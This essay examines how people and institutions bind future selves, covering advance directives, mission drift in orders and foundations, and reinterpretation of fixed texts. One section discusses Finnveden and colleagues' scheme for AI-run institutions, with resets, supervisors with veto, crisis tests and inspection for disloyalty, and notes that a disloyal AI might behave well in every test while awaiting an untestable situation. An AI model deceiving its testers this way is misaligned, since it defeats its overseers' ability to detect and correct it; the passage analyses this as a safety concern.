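Families and doctors face a harder version of the Russian's problem when someone signs instructions for her medical care and later develops dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who struck a visiting medical student as unusually happy. Suppose that, while well, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

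Dworkin thought doctors should follow such a directive. He distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical" interests, which concern what makes their lives good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy an afternoon, but she can no longer form a view of her whole life. When she signed the directive, she still had such a view, and she didn't want her life to end in dementia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people sign with little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and that many don't care so much about how their lives fit together. She thought doctors should protect the interests of the patient in front of them.

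Parfit's remarks on promises support both sides. Margo is not of sound mind, so she can't release anyone from her earlier instructions, any more than Ulysses could. But if little of her memory and character remains, the woman who signed the instructions may have been making decisions about someone else's life. Asking who is better informed doesn't settle the question either, because the signer understood what death and dementia were, but only the patient has lived with the disease. Margo's values may not even have changed, since she may have lost the ability to hold some of them without coming to reject them.

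The case for treating her looks stronger the more she seems like a different person from the one who wrote the directive, because following the directive would then end a contented person's life to satisfy someone else's idea of a good one. Dworkin's defenders can reply that she is the same woman, only ill, and that ignoring her earlier wishes would treat the illness as though it had given her new convictions.

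### Plans for a psychiatric crisis

In a psychiatric advance directive, patients write down which treatment and support they want if a later crisis impairs their judgement. This is closer to Ulysses's arrangement, because the person usually recovers and can say whether the plan was right. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, tested these directives with 394 French adults who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been hospitalised involuntarily in the previous year. Half could get help with the document from a peer worker, someone who has experienced mental illness and supports others as a job.

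| Over 12 months | Offered a peer worker (196 people) | Usual care (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 | 14 |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 | 5 |
| Had staff comply with it | 22 | 5 |
| Had a compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |

The rate of compulsory admission was 13 percentage points lower in the directive group (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 22). That amounts to 26 fewer people admitted compulsorily, but staff complied with a directive for only 22 people in the group. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the peer workers' company or from thinking about warning signs. The treating clinicians also knew which group each patient was in, which could have influenced their decisions.

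Other evidence is mixed. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of five trials in which advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 per cent. *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that reviewers disagree, and that two larger trials each found no overall reduction in compulsory treatment. In research projects, about 30 to 50 per cent of eligible people complete such a document.

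Admission rates are also an odd measure of whether people can bind themselves. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask doctors to keep her in hospital during her next manic episode, however much she protests. If they did, her earlier decision would have held, but the trial would have counted it as a compulsory admission. These documents also had no formal legal framework in France.

### How well do people foresee change?

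Whether people should bind their future selves depends partly on how likely they are to change, which they may underestimate. In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next. The study then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little.

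The weak point of this design is its reliance on memory. Jarrett (2013), writing for the British Psychological Society, objected that data on actual change would make the effect easier to believe. People may predict their future change accurately but exaggerate how different they used to be. The surveys of Americans that found few lasting changes of opinion over four years make this a serious possibility, though they covered a shorter period and different questions. Someone may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. If a researcher asks her to answer as her future self would, her best guess may be her present answer.

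Studies that follow the same people over time avoid relying on memory, but the main dispute about them concerns life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019) found that most of the American adults they studied predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) contested that conclusion, and *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) defended it. Neither side's answer would show how well people predict their values, since someone can become much happier without changing what they care about.

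The question matters in practice to effective altruists, because many of them plan to donate throughout their careers. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* reports an informal count in which roughly half of the people drifted away over five years. Most of the people its author spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Many had since changed city or job, married or had children.

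Losing half the group in five years means losing about 13 per cent a year, and at that rate only 6 per cent would remain after 20 years. But the rate probably falls over time, since someone who has stayed for ten years is less likely to leave than a newcomer, and later estimates show fewer departures among the most committed. These counts also measure behaviour rather than values. A donor who seems to have broken a pledge to give a tenth of his income may have taken a pay cut to work for a charity, or failed to report his gifts.

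A donor who fears such a change can put money into a donor-advised fund. He can't take the money back if he becomes selfish, but he can later recommend which charities should receive it, using what he has learned about which do the most good. The young Russian could have done something similar by placing the estates in a trust for the peasants and letting his older self help decide how to run them. This would protect the peasants if he became greedy, but not if he sincerely came to believe that they were better off with a landlord and used his say in the trust accordingly.

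## Do long-lived institutions keep their founders' purposes?

A trust for the peasants would protect them only as long as its trustees shared the young Russian's aims, and others would eventually replace the trustees he chose. Every church, school or charity that outlives its founder faces the same problem. Mission drift occurs when an organization's working aims move away from its original ones. It can happen even if no member changes her mind, because members leave and newcomers take over.

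### Why purposes slip

Organizations often choose leaders for qualities other than loyalty to the founders' purpose. A hospital for the poor that needs a new wing looks for a trustee who can raise money, and later perhaps for one who is a good lawyer. Each choice is sensible, but if every new board is nine tenths as committed to the poor as the one before, the seventh board after the founders is less than half as committed as they were.

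Leaders may also start to treat the organization's survival as an aim in itself. The sociologist Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties* (1911), which drew mainly on the German Social Democrats. The party existed to replace capitalism, but its leaders now had salaries, newspapers and funds to lose in a clash with the state, and they grew cautious. Michels thought that every large organization ends up under a few leaders of this kind. He called this an iron law, which is too strong, since members do sometimes throw such leaders out. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in ordinary officials. A clerk learns to follow the rules because they usually help people, but comes to value following them as an end in itself and does so even when they don't help.

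Max Weber, another sociologist, studied what happens after a founder dies. The first followers obey him because they think he is extraordinary. Their successors never met him, so they need offices, written rules and a regular income, and they have to guess what he would have said about anything new.

Success can weaken an institution's commitment to its founders' purpose. Members of a strict religious group work hard and spend little, and outsiders who admire them give them money. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, complained that this made his followers rich and that riches then weakened their religion.

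Sometimes an institution largely achieves its founding purpose and adopts a new one. An American foundation that began in 1938 to fight polio had a vaccine by 1955, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. If its supporters had cared about children's health all along, fighting polio was a means to that end, and only the means changed.

Finally, the law may change. For centuries, English donors paid for priests to pray for their souls forever. Parliament abolished these endowments in 1547, regardless of how loyal the priests were to the donors.

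### The Franciscans

Francis of Assisi wanted his friars to own nothing and to live by working and begging. Their Rule, which Pope Honorius III approved in 1223, forbade them to own houses or land, even jointly, or to accept money, even through someone else. Shortly before he died in 1226, Francis wrote a Testament telling the friars not to seek privileges from the pope and not to add explanations to the Rule.

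The order grew quickly, and its leaders wanted churches, books and places to study. In 1230 they asked Pope Gregory IX, who had been a friend of Francis, what they had to obey. Gregory ruled that Francis's Testament did not bind them, because Francis could not bind his successors without their consent. He also let the friars use things that other people owned, and let agents hold donors' money and pay for what the friars needed. In 1245 Innocent IV made the papacy the owner of most of what they used. He also allowed the agents to pay for conveniences as well as necessities, though the order soon declined to use that concession. In 1279 Nicholas III confirmed that friars could use goods without owning them, so a friar could now live in a large, well-stocked convent while owning nothing.

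A minority known as the Spirituals objected that the vow required friars to live like the poor as well as give up ownership. Their opponents reasonably replied that nobody could say exactly how poor a friar had to be, so one who had vowed to live like the poor might commit a mortal sin whenever he ate a good meal.

Pope John XXII settled the dispute by force. In 1317 he ordered the Spirituals to obey their superiors about clothing and stores of food, and in 1318 four who refused died at the stake in Marseille. But in 1322 John also ended the arrangement that had made the friars comfortable, by giving up the papacy's ownership of most of their goods. He argued that it made no sense to say a friar ate a piece of cheese without owning it. The next year he declared it heresy to insist that Christ and his apostles had owned nothing. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, had helped suppress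 the Spirituals, but he could not accept this ruling and fled the papal court in 1328.

Reform came from inside the Franciscan order. In 1368 a lay brother, Paoluccio Trinci, got permission to follow the Rule strictly at a remote hermitage in Umbria. His followers became part of the Observant movement, which attracted famous preachers and gradually won its own superiors. In 1517 Leo X separated the Observants from the less strict Conventuals and gave the Observants' leader first place among Francis's successors. By then the Observants had large convents too. In 1525 one of them, Matteo da Bascio, left his friary to live more strictly. The Capuchins grew out of his protest, and Clement VII approved them in 1528.

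The sociologists Roger Finke and Patricia Wittberg argue in *Organizational Revival from Within* (2000) that the Catholic Church often renews itself this way. Protestants who want a stricter life often leave and start a new sect. Catholics can found or reform an order, which demands more of its members than the Church demands of everyone else, and the Church keeps their energy. This depends on popes being willing to approve the reformers, as the Spirituals discovered. Reform can also fail when an order resists it. The Humiliati, an Italian order that began with simple living and grew rich, resisted so fiercely that one member shot at the archbishop attempting the reform. The pope abolished the order in 1571.

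In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell noticed the same cycle of poverty, palaces and reform in medieval orders. He adds that the money usually stays with the original body rather than going to the reformers. In Spain, however, Observants took over many Conventual houses with royal help. A few friars can start again with nothing because they want to be poor, but a minority of a charity's board who remain loyal to the founder's purpose can't restart its work without the endowment.

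### When may trustees change a purpose?

Courts in English-speaking countries can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, they can do this only if the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor had a wider charitable aim behind it. Many American states now also let courts act when a purpose has become wasteful.

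Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to persuade the public to end slavery. Slavery ended before his trustees had spent the money. His relatives wanted it, but in 1867 a Massachusetts court ordered that it be spent on educating freed slaves.

Courts are much less willing to act when a purpose is merely a poor use of money. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. After Shell bought the oil company in 1979, the gift was worth more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986, and a new foundation in Marin took over. Buck's instructions stayed in force, but nobody knows whether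 she would have given the same ones if she had known how much the gift would be worth.

In 1922 Albert Barnes created a foundation near Philadelphia with about $6 million and his collection of modern paintings. He wanted it to be mainly a school, and ordered that after his death every picture should stay where he had hung it. By 2002 the foundation was short of money. Other foundations promised to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to the centre of Philadelphia, and a judge allowed the move in 2004. The paintings went on show there in 2012, in rooms that reproduce the old arrangement. The judge treated the location as a means to Barnes's purpose, so he could change it under a separate doctrine without using cy-près. Critics thought that keeping the pictures away from the city's art establishment had been part of the purpose.

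The Ford Foundation shows how little a court can do when a founder's purpose is broad. Edsel Ford started it in 1936 with $25,000 to support science, education and charity for the public good. It later received most of the Ford Motor Company's shares, and in 1956 it sold about $650 million worth. Its professional staff later funded civil rights groups and public-interest lawyers. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the staff showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had funded the foundation. But the grants had not broken the charter. It isn't clear that the purpose had drifted either, since the family had also wanted to avoid inheritance tax and keep control of the company.

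Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left $2 million to build a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. The school opened in 1848 and came to be run by a city board. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the board, as a public body, could not turn away Black boys. A Pennsylvania court then replaced the board with private trustees so that the school could keep following the will. Protesters picketed the school for seven months in 1965. Federal courts rejected the new arrangement in 1968, and the first Black pupils then enrolled. The school was much better for abandoning this central term of the will, and it kept most of Girard's purpose because it still educated poor children.

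### Two hundred years, or twenty-five

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5 per cent interest. He calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 and lend out the rest for another century, growing it to more than £4 million. But factories replaced apprenticeships, few borrowers qualified, and the managers invested much of the money elsewhere. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge. The money lasted better than the lending scheme, though Boston had spent part of its payout from the first century on a technical college, which was close to what Franklin wanted.

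Other donors have avoided the problem by setting an end date. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, told his trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932 and the fund closed in 1948, after helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South. The conservative industrialist John Olin reportedly took Henry Ford II's resignation as a warning and wanted his own foundation to close within a generation. It closed in 2005.

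Closing a foundation early has drawbacks. *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* argues that lasting foundations accumulate knowledge and expertise, and that relieving present need often does little to prevent future need. A donor who expects his successors to understand the world better than he does has some reason to leave them money, provided they still care about what he cares about.

### How fast do charities drift?

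Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* asks whether donors should give now or invest and give later. The answer depends partly on how likely a fund is to lose its purpose each year. Trammell made what he called a very tentative estimate of 0.5 per cent a year, after a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years that had fairly clear values and were meant to last. His estimate includes both drift and confiscation but leaves out family trusts, which had done badly. Another early estimate from the effective altruism movement was 2 per cent a year for drift alone, assuming a committed donor and a well-designed fund. Both are little more than informed guesses, but the difference between them has a large effect over a century.

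If the yearly chance of losing the purpose is r, the chance of keeping it for n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of loss | Keeps its purpose for 100 years | Loses it within 100 years | Keeps it for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 39% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% | 87% | 2% |

Even at the higher rate, waiting isn't necessarily a mistake. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows 131-fold in a century. With an 87 per cent chance of losing its purpose, it would still do about 17 times as much good on average as spending the original sum today, if a dollar buys as much good then as it does now. But most such funds would achieve nothing their founders wanted, and 5 per cent is hard to sustain. Gwern's essay *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* gives the example of Wellington Burt's estate, which lost about 75 per cent of its real value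 during almost a century of American growth.

Trammell points out that uncertainty about the rate also favours waiting. If annual rates of 0.5 and 2 per cent are equally likely, a fund has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, the average of 61 per cent at the lower rate and 13 per cent at the higher. If the rate were certainly 1.25 per cent, halfway between them, the chance would be only 28 per cent.

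Historical estimates of institutions' risk of failure are probably too low, because institutions that survive leave more records. Suppose 1,000 charities began in 1800, and 900 of them had a 3 per cent chance of failing each year while the other 100 had a 0.2 per cent chance. The average risk in the first year would be 2.7 per cent. By 2000 about 69 charities would be left, 67 of them from the lower-risk group. A historian who studied only those 69 would estimate a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent, which is far too low for a new charity.

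gwern makes a similar complaint about the whole idea of permanent charities. Islamic law required waqfs, or charitable endowments, to be perpetual. There were a great many of them, and few have survived. Trammell replies that their failures were not independent, since a single conquest can close every waqf in a region. He is right that a thousand closures in one conquest are more like one piece of evidence than a thousand. But a new fund could face a conquest too, and even at 0.5 per cent a year its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only 0.7 per cent.

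It is also hard to say whether an institution has drifted. Trammell mentions ScotsCare, a charity set up centuries ago for poor Scots in London. If the founder cared about Scots in particular, the charity still serves his purpose. If he chose them because he saw them as the neediest people around, it would now serve his purpose better by helping someone else.

People who design new funds therefore have to decide how much change to allow. Founders Pledge proposed a legally fixed but very broad objective, to benefit all sentient beings as much as possible. An objective this broad leaves room for new moral ideas, but it would be hard to prove in court that trustees had betrayed it. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that Founders Pledge later launched a fund with $1 million and a committee of experts who share its purpose. Trammell passes on a suggestion to replace committee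 members one at a time, so that no single successor can change everything. That would slow a sudden takeover, but a gradual decline like the hospital board's could continue.

### Could institutions run by AI stay loyal?

Finnveden and colleagues think institutions could probably remove almost all internal drift if AI systems as capable as people did the work. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

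Their scheme starts by storing the founders' purpose in a mind instead of only in a document. In hard cases, the institution would consult fresh copies of that mind, which would hear the facts in different orders and then discuss the answer. Verdicts that depended on the order would be a warning sign. Other systems would do the daily work, and the institution would often reset them to a state it had already tested. Systems that needed long experience would work under supervisors who had seen less and could veto anything dangerous. The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

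If the Franciscan order were run by a system that needed an earlier copy's approval for changes, the system would have to persuade a copy made in 1223 before it could build a storeroom. The order also wouldn't have to recruit successors, who might prefer comfort or want to keep their jobs.

All of this assumes that developers can give an AI the intended purpose, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect the problem to be solvable with enough time, partly because these systems would not need to be smarter than people. But they admit that a disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a situation that the testers could not imitate. Inspecting its workings might expose it, if the inspectors could understand them. Frequent resets could also wrong the systems, if those systems have interests that matter morally.

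A supervisor who knows less may also mistake learning for corruption. Finnveden and colleagues suggest treating a more experienced system as having drifted if a less informed version hears an accurate summary of its views and is confident that the experienced system has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Copies of Stephen Girard's mind might well have concluded that admitting Black pupils broke such a rule. The same methods would suppress changes that come from reflection, though Finnveden and colleagues hope most institutions would want to keep those changes. An institution that greatly feared drift could also forbid philosophy, or even halt technological progress, to keep its systems from facing unfamiliar questions.

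The scheme also does not prevent changes imposed from outside. Parliament could still abolish an AI-run endowment, and courts could overrule its founder. Finnveden and colleagues' claim that an institution could last for millions of years applies only to one with overwhelming military and economic power. Such an institution would also have to treat its own survival as a means to its purpose, and its supervisors would have to prevent survival from becoming an end in itself, as it did for the leaders Michels studied.

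## Can a fixed text hold values in place?

Until someone can store a purpose in a mind, founders have to leave it in words. Words at least are easy to copy exactly. But people can change what they do under a text without altering a letter of it:

- A word changes its sense, so later readers take the sentence differently.
- Readers keep the old sense but apply it to facts the writers didn't know.
- Readers treat a narrow rule as one case of a broader principle, or the reverse.
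- Rulings pile up, and people consult them instead of the text.
- Judges add conditions until the rule never applies.

Not all of these are value drift. Readers may want exactly what the writers wanted and only live in a different world.

### Words that change their sense

In 1787 the framers of the United States Constitution promised each state federal protection against "domestic Violence". They meant riots and rebellions inside a state, such as the rising of indebted farmers that Massachusetts had just put down. Americans now almost always use the phrase to mean violence within a family. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, argues that the new usage doesn't change the clause's meaning, because it can't change what the framers communicated. Some of his critics reply that this is clear without a historian, since the words around the phrase concern invasion.

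A shift in meaning that nobody notices is more likely to mislead. The Eighth Amendment (1791) bans "cruel and unusual punishments". The legal scholar John Stinneford argues that "unusual" then meant contrary to long usage, whereas modern readers take it to mean rare. Solum adopts this history only for illustration, but the two meanings would lead to different rulings. Under the old one, the amendment would ban a new cruel punishment even if most states had adopted it, and would allow one used for centuries even if hardly any court still imposed it. A judge who read "unusual" as "rare" could get both cases wrong while sharing all of the framers' values.

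### New facts and lending at interest

Medieval Christians thought the Bible forbade usury, meaning any profit a lender made from the loan itself. In Luke's gospel, Jesus tells his followers to lend, "hoping for nothing again". In 1179 a Church council denied notorious usurers Christian burial, and another in 1311–12 declared it heresy to insist that usury was not a sin.

A lender could still ask for compensation. If lending 100 florins forced him to borrow elsewhere at a cost of 5, he could charge the 5 to cover his loss. Theologians disagreed about whether a merchant could also charge for the 5 he would likely have gained by buying wool with the money instead. Thomas Aquinas did not allow this charge to be set in advance, but by the sixteenth century many theologians did. As trade grew, more lenders had something profitable to give up, and the exception came to cover almost every loan.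 In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV repeated both the ban and the exceptions. In 1830 Rome told confessors to leave alone people who lent at the legal rate, and the canon law code of 1917 allowed such interest.

The American judge and historian John Noonan concluded in *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury* (1957) that the Church's only strict dogma on usury was that profit on a loan without a just title is sinful, and that the Church had never abandoned it. Yet in 1993 he listed usury among the moral teachings that the Church had changed. John Henry Newman's tests for true development of doctrine address this kind of case. New opportunities explain much of the change, but Aquinas knew about merchants, so his successors must also have changed their minds about what counts as a loss. Whether values drifted depends on why people had opposed usury. The aim of protecting the poor survives in the condemnation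 of excessive rates, but few Catholic bankers now think it wrong to earn money without work or risk.

### How broad is the rule?

Muslims have had a similar argument about the Qur'an's ban on *riba*, literally "increase". One verse permits trade and forbids *riba*, and another tells believers not to take it "doubled and multiplied". Some modern scholars think the ban concerned lenders who doubled the debts of people unable to pay. On this reading, its principle is to prevent exploitation, so moderate bank interest is lawful. Most jurists hold that the ban covers any agreed increase on a loan. In 1985 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah condemned all bank interest, but in 2002 a body of scholars at al-Azhar in Cairo approved fixed returns on bank deposits.

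Islamic banks found a way to finance purchases without charging interest, which Islamic law bans. A customer who wants a car costing $10,000 asks the bank to buy it and sell it to him for $11,000, payable in a year. He pays what he would have paid on a loan at 10 per cent, but the transaction is a sale, and the bank owns the car for a time and bears some risk. So people who interpret the ban by its purpose and people who interpret it by its form can end up with much the same payments.

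In the United States, the Supreme Court made a constitutional rule more demanding by reading it more broadly. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The majority thought that the amendment guaranteed legal but not social equality, and that if Black people saw separation as a badge of inferiority, that was their own choice. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Court held unanimously that separate schools are inherently unequal.

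The table shows how the outcome depends on the breadth of the principle:

| What "equal protection" forbids | Separate schools | Preferring men to manage a dead relative's estate | Preferring Black applicants to university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying freed slaves basic rights, such as owning property | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keeping Black Americans in a lower caste | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
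| Sorting people by race | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sorting people by race or sex without a very good reason | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on the reason |

The US Supreme Court struck down a preference for men over women to administer estates in 1971 and race-conscious university admissions in 2023. In the 2023 case, justices on both sides claimed to be following *Brown v. Board of Education*, so the meaning of that 1954 ruling was also in dispute.

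In *Brown* the Court relied partly on new facts, since public schooling mattered far more in 1954 than in 1868. But new facts don't explain the whole change. Justice Harlan, the lone dissenter in *Plessy*, wrote that everyone knew Louisiana's purpose was to keep Black passengers away from white ones. His colleagues could have known it too. It is also uncertain whether *Brown* moved away from the Fourteenth Amendment's original meaning. The legal scholar Michael McConnell pointed out in 1995 that majorities in Congress repeatedly voted for bills against segregated schools in the early 1870s. The legal historian Michael Klarman replied that those votes came too late to show what people understood in 1868, when segregated schools were common.

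### An eye for an eye

Exodus, Leviticus and Deuteronomy all prescribe "eye for eye", and Deuteronomy adds that judges must show no pity. Josephus, a Jewish historian writing in the 90s CE, described the penalty as real mutilation unless the victim accepted money. By about 200, when rabbis compiled the law book Mishnah, the penalty was a payment to the victim for the injury, pain, medical care, lost time and humiliation. Judges priced the injury by estimating how much less the victim would now sell for as a slave.

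In the *Babylonian Talmud*, a later compilation built around the Mishnah, rabbis try to prove that "an eye for an eye" had always meant payment in money. Simon ben Yohai asks what a court could do to a blind man who put out someone's eye, since the law must be the same for everybody. An objector answers that courts could blind offenders where possible and release the rest. Another school argues that the offender might die while losing his eye, which would take a life as well as an eye. The reply is that a court could first judge whether he would survive, as courts did before a flogging.

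Several more proofs meet similar objections, but nobody treats the failures as a reason to doubt the conclusion. When the rabbis discuss Rabbi Eliezer's statement that the verse means a real eye, they refuse to believe he disagreed with so many authorities. Rav Ashi explains that Eliezer only wanted judges to value the offender's eye instead of the victim's. Earlier rulings had come to outweigh the verse, and even the plain words of a dissenting rabbi.

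The practice of paying may be older than these arguments. The Book of Numbers forbids taking a ransom for a murderer's life, which suggests that people who had done lesser harm could pay a ransom instead of being punished. The verse's literal meaning also kept some influence. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Kamma 84* treats it as an ideal that human courts can only approximate, and cites the rule that an offender who has paid must still ask for forgiveness.

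### Debts and disobedient sons

Deuteronomy also cancels debts every seventh year, and warns people not to refuse loans as that year approaches. In the first century BCE, the sage Hillel saw people refusing anyway and introduced the prosbul, a document in which a lender handed his debts over to a court so that he could still collect them. COJS's *Sifre Deuteronomy 113*, a translation of an early rabbinic commentary, bases this on the wording of the verse, which releases what "your brothers" owe you and so does not cover debts that a lender has given to a court. Maimonides, whose twelfth-century code Sefaria translates, was more cautious. He held that the prosbul worked only because the cancellation in force by then rested on rabbinic authority, and that it would have no effect on a cancellation required by the Torah itself.

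Two commands in the same text, to cancel debts every seventh year and to lend to the poor, had come into conflict. Hillel gave up the cancellation so that people would keep lending. If both commands existed to help the poor, he changed only the means, though a poor man who had been counting on having his debts cancelled might have disagreed.

The rabbis narrowed another law by adding conditions. Deuteronomy orders the men of a town to stone a stubborn and rebellious son to death if his parents bring him to the elders. The rabbis ruled that he must have stolen from his father, eaten the proceeds on someone else's property, and consumed both meat and wine. Both parents had to want him punished. Neither could be lame, blind, deaf, mute or missing a hand, because the parents had to take hold of him, bring him out, point to "this our son", and say that he would not hear them. Only offences during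 about three months of his youth counted, and judges had to flog him for a first offence before they could try him for a second.

Rabbi Judah added that the rebellious son's mother and father must have identical voices, since the verse mentions "our voice", and therefore the same appearance and height. In Posen Library's translation, *Bavli Sanhedrin*, the conclusion is that no court had ever convicted such a son or ever would, and that God gave the law so that people could earn a reward by studying it. Rabbi Jonathan disagreed, saying he had seen such a son and sat on his grave.

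These rabbis probably had no power to execute anyone, so the discussion is better evidence of their values than of what courts had once done. They evidently found the penalty intolerable but kept every word of the law.

### Is a constitution's meaning fixed?

Americans have argued more openly about such changes because many think judges have no right to make them. Originalists hold that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. Solum divides this view into two claims: each provision's meaning is fixed when people write and ratify it (the Fixation Thesis), and that meaning should bind judges and officials (the Constraint Principle).

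Solum finds the Fixation Thesis almost obvious. To understand a thirteenth-century letter, a reader has to know what its words meant in the thirteenth century. He thinks most opponents of originalism really reject constraint. Ronald Dworkin, for example, agreed that Milton's "gay" could not have meant homosexual, but thought that long practice could sometimes override the Constitution's text.

Solum separates interpretation, which means working out what a text communicated, from construction, which means deciding what legal effect to give it. Vague words leave a "construction zone", where judges must use their own values. Some originalists would shrink this zone by having judges defer to the legislature whenever the text is unclear.

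Fixed meaning therefore holds values in place only if people accept the Constraint Principle. Solum says this principle needs a moral argument, which the Fixation Thesis doesn't supply. Respect for the text is itself a value, and any generation can lose it.

David Strauss, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, defends the rival view in *The Living Constitution* (2010), arguing that American judges mostly reason from earlier decisions and change the law a little at a time, as English judges did for centuries without a written constitution. He presents *Brown* as the last step after a series of cases in which the Court had found one segregated university after another unequal. He thinks the text matters most where people need a settled answer more than a perfect one, such as the date a president leaves office.

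His method depends on judges' present sense of what is fair and workable, because precedent alone would have preserved *Plessy*. The method can slow changes in values but isn't meant to stop them.

Jack Balkin of Yale tries to combine the two views in *Living Originalism* (2011). He would bind judges to the original meaning of the words but not to the results the framers expected. Judges must follow the framers' exact rules, such as the minimum age of 35 for a president, but each generation has to work out what their general principles, such as equal protection, require. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Laying Claim to the Constitution* (2017) takes a similar position.

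The main difficulty is deciding how general the original principle was. Solum suspects that words such as "cruel" communicated the framers' own idea of cruelty, not whatever later readers might consider cruel. If he is right, Balkin gives judges more freedom than the text does, whereas on Balkin's view two judges can follow the same fixed meaning and reach opposite results. McGinnis and Rappaport (2024) write in *What Is Original Public Meaning?* that even committed originalists agree on the goal of finding a text's meaning at enactment but disagree about what that meaning consists of.

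### What "bear arms" meant

Searchable collections of old texts might settle some of these disputes. The Second Amendment (1791) refers to the need for a militia and protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that people may keep guns for self-defence. Justice Scalia wrote that "bear arms" meant to carry weapons, and that it clearly meant military service only when followed by "against".

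The linguist Dennis Baron then searched two large collections of writing that Brigham Young University had put online. He found about 1,500 separate uses of "bear arms" from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and only a handful had nothing to do with war, soldiering or other organized armed action. This is strong evidence that the military sense was the usual one in writing.

It is weaker evidence about what the amendment meant. Such collections contain many official papers, whose writers were concerned with armies, and few records of how farmers talked about hunting. The counts may therefore reflect what people wrote about rather than what the phrase could mean. The amendment also protects keeping arms, which isn't a military idiom. Pennsylvania's declaration of rights (1776) gave the people a right to bear arms "for the defence of themselves and the state", which each side can read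 in its own favour. Both sides accept that the amendment's meaning is fixed but still disagree about what it is.

### Why change goes through interpretation

A society that can easily rewrite a text has less reason to reinterpret it. Reformers who want to amend the US Constitution usually need two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Any 13 states can therefore block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. Reformers need only five of the nine justices to change how the Supreme Court reads a clause.

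In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment to let it regulate child labour. Too few states ratified it, but in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a federal child labour law. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by government, was not ratified by its 1982 deadline, but by then judges were striking down many laws that discriminated by sex under the equal protection clause. Strauss concludes from cases like these that formal amendments have mattered much less than people suppose.

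By contrast, Alabama's 1901 constitution, which was far easier to change, gained more than 900 amendments. The political scientists Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue, however, that a country's habits of amendment matter more than how difficult the formal rules make it. Scripture is the extreme case, because Deuteronomy forbids anyone to add to God's commands or take away from them. The rabbis had no legislature that could amend the law, which helps to explain why they interpreted the parents' "voice" so ingeniously in the law of the rebellious son.

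### May one generation bind the next?

Jefferson thought that the living should not have to work around the dead at all. Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, starts from the claim that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. They may use it and enjoy its produce during their lives, but may not burden it for those who come after. His argument runs roughly as follows:

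1. A man's rights over land end when he dies, so he has no natural right to load it with debts for his successors.
2. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so a whole generation can't do this either.
3. People also govern themselves only while they live.
4. So a generation's debts, laws and constitution lose their authority when that generation has gone.

He used a French table of deaths to work out when that happens. By his calculation, half of the people over 21 alive at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that long. The term depends on how long people live, so if everyone's adult life lasted 600 years, the term would be about 300 years.

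Jefferson foresaw the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law that expires on its own is much easier to control than one that must be repealed.

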